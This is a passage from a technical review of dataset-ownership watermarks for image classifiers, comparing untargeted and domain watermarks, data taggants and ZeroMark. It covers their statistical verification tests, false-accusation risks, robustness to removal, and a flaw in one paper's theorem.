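It is less clear which classes the modified images come from. A tenth of CIFAR-10's training set is 5,000 images, exactly the size of one class. But the authors also say that they picked the images with the largest gradients, and they couldn't have been selective if they had needed every image in a class. On Tiny ImageNet, a tenth of the training set is 10,000 images and each class has 500, so at the stated rate the modified images must have come from at least 20 classes.

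There are also signs that the model learns the style properly. In the appendix, the loss on the secret style is an average over the whole dataset, so a network that labeled every transformed picture an airplane would have a high loss. The success rates are also just below ordinary accuracy on all three datasets: 90.45% against 90.86%, 82.00% against 84.58%, and 58.06% against 59.10%. One would expect this if the model classifies pictures in the secret style about as well as ordinary ones. The success rate of a shortcut can exceed ordinary accuracy. BadNets reached 100% on Tiny ImageNet with a model that classified only 60% of ordinary pictures correctly.

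This makes a backdoor less likely but doesn't rule it out. Guo and colleagues plotted the model's internal features and found that transformed pictures of class 0 were close to ordinary ones, at a normalised distance of 0.40, compared with 1.84 in the benign model. The shortcut would produce the same plot. Settling the question would require transforming pictures from the other classes and counting how many the watermarked model assigns to the target, but the paper doesn't give a breakdown by class.

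Later papers differ in how they classify the domain watermark. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Data Taggants*, list it among backdoor watermarks, while Zhu and colleagues group it with watermarks that cause no misclassification. In their survey, Li and colleagues call it a "harmless and covert alternative" to backdoors.

### Detecting and removing it

Keeping the correct labels and limiting the pixel changes makes the modified images hard to spot, but the limit of 16 is not strict enough to make the changes invisible. Bouaziz and colleagues used the same limit on ImageNet photographs and saw weak patterns in some of them, which they thought could pass for film grain. Their objective also included a term to discourage visible changes, which the domain watermark lacks. Guo and colleagues found that a tighter limit lowers the success rate but hardly affects ordinary accuracy, so an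 owner can hide the changes better by accepting a less reliable watermark. They also report promising success when they modified only 1% of the images. They did not test the domain watermark against filters that search the training set for suspicious images, as Li and his coauthors had done with the untargeted watermark.

The verification images are much more conspicuous, and a company could try to screen them out. ShrinkPad, a defence that checks queries by transforming the input, caught 87 of 900 verification images that the model had classified correctly. SCALE-UP, which checks whether a prediction stays the same when pixel values change, separated 1,000 verification images from 1,000 ordinary ones with an AUROC of about 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Guo and colleagues suggest the verification images are hard to detect because the model treats them like normal members of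 their class.

However, both defences look for signs of a backdoor. A company could instead reject images that look nothing like the ones it usually receives, and the authors describe the verification images as "not natural and very special". They don't report testing a general detector for unusual images.

Neural Cleanse, which inspects the trained model, did not flag the watermark either. The pattern it reconstructed for the target class was dense, and its anomaly score stayed below the usual threshold of 2. This is weak evidence against the shortcut, because Neural Cleanse is designed to detect small triggers, and the watermark is a style that covers the whole image.

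The watermark was hard to remove with standard methods. Fine-tuning for 100 epochs had little effect on the success rate or ordinary accuracy. When Guo and colleagues pruned the network, both fell together, so an infringer would have to damage the model to remove the watermark. These results are easier to trust than the pruning results for the untargeted watermark, because the domain watermark's success rate counts correct answers, which a badly damaged model seldom gives by accident.

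The researchers also trained models with L2D, a method for handling unfamiliar styles. On CIFAR-10, the watermark's success rate was still 86.1%. On Tiny ImageNet, it fell to 42.0%, but ordinary accuracy also fell, to 48.6%. The harmful degree there was 0.58, above the 0.5 threshold that is part of the paper's criterion for a harmful watermark, although Ĥ remained negative at −0.26.

The watermark also carries over well to networks other than the one used to prepare it. Guo and colleagues used each of four networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-34, VGG-16 and VGG-19) to make a protected version of CIFAR-10, then trained all four on each version. Success rates ranged from 89.0% to 92.4% across the sixteen combinations, whereas UBW-C had dropped below 80% when the network changed. All four networks are convolutional, so the experiment provides little evidence about vision transformers, which process an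 image as a sequence of patches.

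## How a suspect model is tested, and what later studies found

To judge from a suspect model's answers whether it learned from the protected data, both papers use a paired t-test, a standard statistical test for before-and-after measurements. As in the 2020 scheme, the dataset owner submits each picture both unaltered and altered (with the trigger or in the secret style), but now records how far the predicted probability of the true class falls. Comparing each picture with itself removes the effect of some pictures being harder than others.

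### One test and its mirror image

Let P be the probability of the true class on the ordinary picture and P′ the probability on the altered one, so that the fall is d = P − P′. From m pictures the owner computes the average fall d̄, the standard deviation s of the falls, and

t = (d̄ − τ) / (s / √m).

The denominator is the standard error, which estimates how much the average would vary from one random set of pictures to another. So t is the number of standard errors between the average fall and the margin τ, which is 0.25 in both papers.

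With the untargeted watermark, Li and colleagues accuse a model if the average fall is significantly *larger* than τ, because the trigger should make a watermarked model's answers much worse. With the domain watermark, Guo and colleagues accuse it if the fall is significantly *smaller* than τ, because a watermarked model should do almost as well on pictures in the strange style as on ordinary ones. In both cases, the p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this incriminating from a model whose true average fall is exactly τ.

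On CIFAR-10, the trigger lowered the true-class probability of a model trained on UBW-P data by an average of 0.76 over 100 pictures, which is 0.51 above the margin τ. A standard deviation of about 0.25 would fit the published p-value of 10⁻³⁶ and would put the average about 20 standard errors above the margin. For a benign model, the average drop was 0.00 (p = 1.00). The domain watermark produced the opposite pattern. The watermarked model's probability fell by only 0.04, well under the margin (p = 10⁻⁵⁴), while the benign model's fell by 0.80 (p = 1.00).

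The papers also tested a second kind of innocent model, which carries a watermark with a different trigger or style from the owner's. All results are below, with p-values in brackets.

| Watermark and data | Fall, watermarked model | Fall, benign model | Fall, model with another trigger or style |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBW-P, CIFAR-10 | 0.76 (10⁻³⁶) | 0.00 (1.00) | −0.03 (1.00) |
| UBW-P, ImageNet subset | 0.80 (10⁻¹⁰) | 0.02 (1.00) | 0.13 (0.97) |
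| UBW-C, CIFAR-10 | 0.61 (10⁻¹⁴) | 0.02 (1.00) | 0.19 (0.97) |
| UBW-C, ImageNet subset | 0.48 (0.0032) | 0.14 (0.96) | 0.06 (1.00) |
| Domain watermark, CIFAR-10 | 0.04 (10⁻⁵⁴) | 0.80 (1.00) | 0.79 (1.00) |
| Domain watermark, STL-10 | 0.04 (10⁻⁴⁶) | 0.78 (0.98) | 0.68 (0.95) |
| Domain watermark, Tiny ImageNet | 0.10 (10⁻⁶) | 0.67 (1.00) | 0.50 (0.90) |

Every verdict is correct at the usual 5% significance level. The weakest result is for UBW-C on ImageNet, where Li and colleagues had only 50 test pictures of the source class and used 30 of them. On CIFAR-10, even 20 pictures gave p-values of about 10⁻⁷ for UBW-P and 10⁻³ for UBW-C, so an owner can test a model with a few dozen queries.

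### When the untargeted watermark accuses the wrong model

A tiny p-value shows that the result is not due to chance in which pictures the owner picked. It is little help in judging how often innocent models cross the margin, because all 100 pictures go to the same model. Estimating that rate would require testing many innocent models, trained in different ways by different people.

Bouaziz and colleagues make the related objection that nobody has proved an innocent model stays within the fall of τ that the test allows. They add that the earlier work gives no theoretical or empirical support for its choice of threshold. This second objection is a little harsh, because Li and colleagues tried six values of τ on CIFAR-10, though their results do show how delicate the choice is.

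With UBW-P, the test made no false accusations at any of the six values of τ. With UBW-C, it wrongly flagged a model watermarked with a different trigger whenever τ was 0.1 or less (p = 0.0049 at 0.1). At 0.15 the p-value was 0.13, but with 400 pictures of the same kind it would be about 0.01. This model's average fall was 0.19, so a larger sample would give stronger evidence that the fall exceeds 0.15. Only a τ above 0.19 protects this model however many pictures the owner uses, and the chosen value of 0.25 is not far above that.

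Li and colleagues attribute the false accusations to the watermark being untargeted. Any wrong answer counts against the suspect, so anything that disturbs the model looks like evidence. The choice of pictures adds to the problem, because the owner uses only those the model classifies correctly. P therefore starts high, and a square that hides part of the picture can hardly raise it. On ImageNet, the UBW-C trigger lowered P by 0.14 even for a benign model. With τ at 0.1 and enough pictures, the test would flag a company that had never used a watermarked dataset.

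Without this selection, though, an inaccurate model could escape detection, because its probability for the true class may be too low to fall by 0.25. The domain watermark's test, which works in reverse, could wrongly flag an innocent model. If the model gives the true class a probability of only 0.2 on ordinary pictures, the fall can't exceed 0.2, so the test will flag it however it classifies pictures in the strange style. An owner can prevent this by using only pictures that the suspect classifies with high confidence, and any fair version of the test would have to require this.

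### Innocent models that generalise well

The bigger worry with the domain watermark is that the test could flag an innocent model because it handles unfamiliar styles well. Guo and colleagues admit that they "cannot ensure this problem will never happen", but consider it very unlikely, since only the owner knows the style and the range of possible styles is enormous.

They tested two ways of training a more adaptable model. The first was strong data augmentation, which means training on randomly flipped, rotated, distorted and recoloured copies of the pictures. On CIFAR-10 this raised a benign model's accuracy on the verification images from 13% to 30%, but the fall was still 0.76 and the p-value 1.00. On Tiny ImageNet the accuracy stayed at 6%. The second was L2D, the method for unfamiliar styles that they had also used to try to remove the watermark. A benign CIFAR-10 model trained with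 L2D had a fall of 0.60 and a p-value of 0.71, so the test again did not flag the model.

The last two numbers are inconsistent. Each fall must lie between −1 and 1, so if 100 falls average 0.60, even the widest possible spread puts the average more than four standard errors above 0.25, and the p-value should be above 0.9999. Several other p-values for innocent models in the paper have the same problem, including the 0.90 for Tiny ImageNet in the table. If the researchers averaged p-values over several training runs, at least one L2D run came closer to a false accusation than the average fall suggests. If they miscalculated, the innocent models are less likely to be falsely accused than the paper reports.

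All of these models were VGG or ResNet networks. A harder test would be a large vision model pretrained on hundreds of millions of varied pictures, which would include far more styles than any augmentation of CIFAR-10 can supply. Guo and colleagues didn't try one. They argue instead that no existing method lets a network generalise to every unseen style, but a network only has to generalise to the owner's style to be falsely accused.

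As a legal fallback, Guo and colleagues imagine an official institute where companies would have to register every commercial model before putting it online, along with digital fingerprints of the model files and the training data. After a positive test, the institute could demand the registered dataset and search it for the protected pictures. If it found none, the accuser would pay the company a settlement. They conclude that a rare false accusation would not harm the innocent company's interests.

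Such an institute would make errors much less harmful, because a positive watermark result would only justify an inspection, which would then supply the proof. But a fingerprint only shows that a file hasn't changed since registration. A dishonest company could register a clean dataset and train on another, and the institute would then have to rely on the watermark again. An innocent company under inspection would have to open its training data to outsiders, which many would consider a harm even with compensation.

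### The flaw in Theorem 2

Guo and colleagues also offer a theorem about how well a model must do on the verification images before the owner can accuse it. It assumes that the true-class probability on ordinary pictures is above some number η. The owner can then reject the hypothesis of innocence if the verification success rate V satisfies

√(m − 1) · (V − η + τ) − t_α · √(V − V²) > 0,

where t_α is the cut-off of the t-distribution for the chosen significance level.

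The proof goes wrong in its first step. A model is guilty when P < P′ + τ, or equivalently P′ > P − τ. Since P is above η, a guilty model must have P′ > η − τ. But the proof treats every model that meets this weaker condition as guilty.

With η = 0.5 and τ = 0.25, a model with P = 1 and P′ = 0.3 satisfies the proof's condition, because 0.3 is greater than 0.25. But its true-class probability has fallen by 0.7, so the model is innocent by the paper's definition.

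The paper's experiments come close to a real example. With the same η and τ and a 5% significance level, the formula would flag any model that got 33 of 100 verification images right. The innocent model with strong augmentation got 30% right, which would be enough to flag it with 400 images, although the actual t-test gave it a p-value of 1.00.

Replacing η with 1, the highest value P can take, repairs this step. The owner would then need about 82 correct answers out of 100. A second gap remains because the proof substitutes V, a share of correct labels, for P′, a probability. A model can label every verification image correctly while giving the true class a probability of only 0.3. The repaired formula therefore suits a test that uses only labels. Neither gap affects the p-values in the table, which came from running the t-test directly, without the theorem.

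### A test with a known error rate

Bouaziz and colleagues designed data taggants to provide the missing guarantee against false positives. The owner generates images of random noise, called keys, and assigns each a random label. The owner then makes faint changes to the training images so that models trained on them learn to give the keys those labels. A model that wasn't trained on these images can match a key's label only by chance. If there are 1,000 classes and the owner checks the model's ten most likely answers, that chance is 1% for each key, however well or badly the model generalises.

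By the binomial distribution, the false-accusation rate, meaning the chance that an innocent model matches at least nine keys out of ten, is then about 10⁻¹⁷. The actual guarantee is slightly weaker because the researchers generated 20 keys and kept the ten that were easiest to plant, so the remaining labels were no longer purely random. In the main experiment on ImageNet, which changed only 0.1% of the images, watermarked models matched 87.5% of the keys on average and were as accurate on ordinary pictures as models trained on clean data.

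This calculation doesn't work for either of Li's watermarks, because both tests depend on the probability a model assigns to the *true* class. For a model that wasn't trained on the protected data, that probability depends on how good the model is. Data taggants have a different weakness. Their test can miss models that were trained on the protected data. When the owner prepared the data with a ResNet-18 and the infringer trained a small vision transformer with different augmentation, only one key in ten matched.

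### Outside tests of the untargeted watermark

*SoK* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a survey with its own experiments, tested both forms of the untargeted watermark on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and PubFig, a set of celebrity faces. The check detected the watermark correctly 85% to 89% of the time for UBW-P, 80% to 85% for UBW-C, and 93% to 97% for BadNets. These results are less favorable than the original p-values, but the paper doesn't separate missed infringers from false accusations, a difference that is important to an owner considering going to court.

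On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, UBW-C lowered ordinary accuracy by 5.6 points, almost exactly the loss that Li and colleagues had reported, and UBW-P lowered it by 0.6 points. But BadNets lowered it by 7.7 points, up from one point in the original experiments, so the comparison between targeted and untargeted watermarks seems to depend heavily on how the networks are trained.

Du and colleagues then tried to disrupt the check. Training with differential privacy cut the CIFAR-10 models' accuracy to around 70% but lowered detection by only three to five points. Neural Cleanse lowered detection more, from 88% to 77% for UBW-P and from 84% to 72% for UBW-C, so it seems able to weaken the evidence even though it can't reconstruct either trigger.

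*HoneyImage* reports worse results for UBW. Zhu and colleagues tested only the poisoned-label form, mostly on medical images and satellite photographs. They trained one model on public data alone and another on the same data plus the private, watermarked part, then used AUROC to measure how well the owner could tell the two apart. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. UBW reached 0.76 on skin lesions and 0.82 on scans of abdominal organs, compared with 0.85 and nearly 1.00 for BadNets. With other networks, UBW's skin-lesion score rose to 0.92 for VGG-11 but fell to 0.48 for ResNet-18 and 0.41 for DenseNet-121.

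The test conditions were unfavorable to UBW. Only about 1% of the pictures in each dataset were watermarked, a tenth of the rate in Li's main experiments, and the score is based on one picture at a time, while the t-test pools 100. Pooling can make a modest signal into strong evidence, so a score of 0.76 might well be enough for a reliable verdict, but pooling can't make up for a score of 0.41.

Zhu and colleagues also scored harmlessness, as the share of verification images that the infringing model classifies correctly. UBW scored 2% on skin lesions and 0.4% on organ scans, compared with 99% and 95% for their own method. These numbers exaggerate the contrast, because the verification images were also training images that UBW had mislabelled, so a low score partly shows that the model memorised the wrong labels. Like Guo's harmful degree, the score also does not measure whether the errors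 are predictable.

UBW and BadNets received identical stealth scores (0.957 on skin lesions, where 1 means no visible change), as expected, since both stamp the same kind of patch. The measure compares only pixels, so it doesn't detect the wrong labels. The scores also give no information about UBW-C, whose main advantage is its stealth.

### What the owner's queries give away

Each of these tests reveals the secret pattern to the suspect. In *ZeroMark* (2024), Guo, Li and colleagues criticised earlier work, including their own, for this. They argue that existing methods assume verification happens once and in private, but that a company that learns the pattern from one test can block it or train it out of the model. A second test, perhaps by a court's expert, might then find nothing.

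ZeroMark tests a model without sending it any watermarked pictures. The owner starts from ordinary pictures and moves each one to the nearest point on the model's decision boundary. He then adds small random noise many times and uses the model's responses to estimate the gradient at that point, the direction of change that affects the decision most. In a watermarked model, this direction tends to resemble the secret pattern. The owner compares the two on his own computer and runs a statistical test on the similarities, so the company never receives the pattern.

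The resemblance is weak in any single picture. In a trial with BadNets on CIFAR-10, only about 26% of the gradients for the target class resembled the pattern more closely than every gradient for the other classes. But with 100 pictures, the chance of finding at least one such gradient is practically 100%. This method needs many more queries than the t-test, which uses two per picture, because each gradient estimate requires many noisy copies of a picture.

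The theory behind ZeroMark assumes a BadNets trigger with a target class. The paper's example queries include the domain watermark, but an untargeted watermark has no target class for the owner to examine, so the method doesn't obviously carry over to it.

An infringer can also act before the owner queries the model. In a 2025 study of evasion that covered both of Li's watermarks, Zhu, Liang and colleagues found that an infringer could train a useful model that the ownership tests did not detect.

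### Beyond image classifiers

Li and Guo designed both watermarks for image classifiers, and the outside tests described here also use only images. The ownership tests need a fixed list of classes, one of which is correct, and a system that generates text or images doesn't have one. The voice-recording watermark by Guo, Guo and colleagues has the same aim as the domain watermark but is a separate method.

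Du and colleagues point to FunctionMarker as an idea similar to the domain watermark, but for language models. The owner adds specific pieces of knowledge to a text dataset and later asks a suspect model questions that only a model trained on the dataset should be able to answer.

Du and colleagues consider domain watermarks promising for large models in general. They reason that models tend to memorise difficult examples, and that an infringer who filtered these out would lose accuracy. This argument doesn't fit Guo and colleagues' method, because the difficult pictures never appear in the released dataset, and an infringer who found the faintly changed pictures could delete them with little loss of accuracy.
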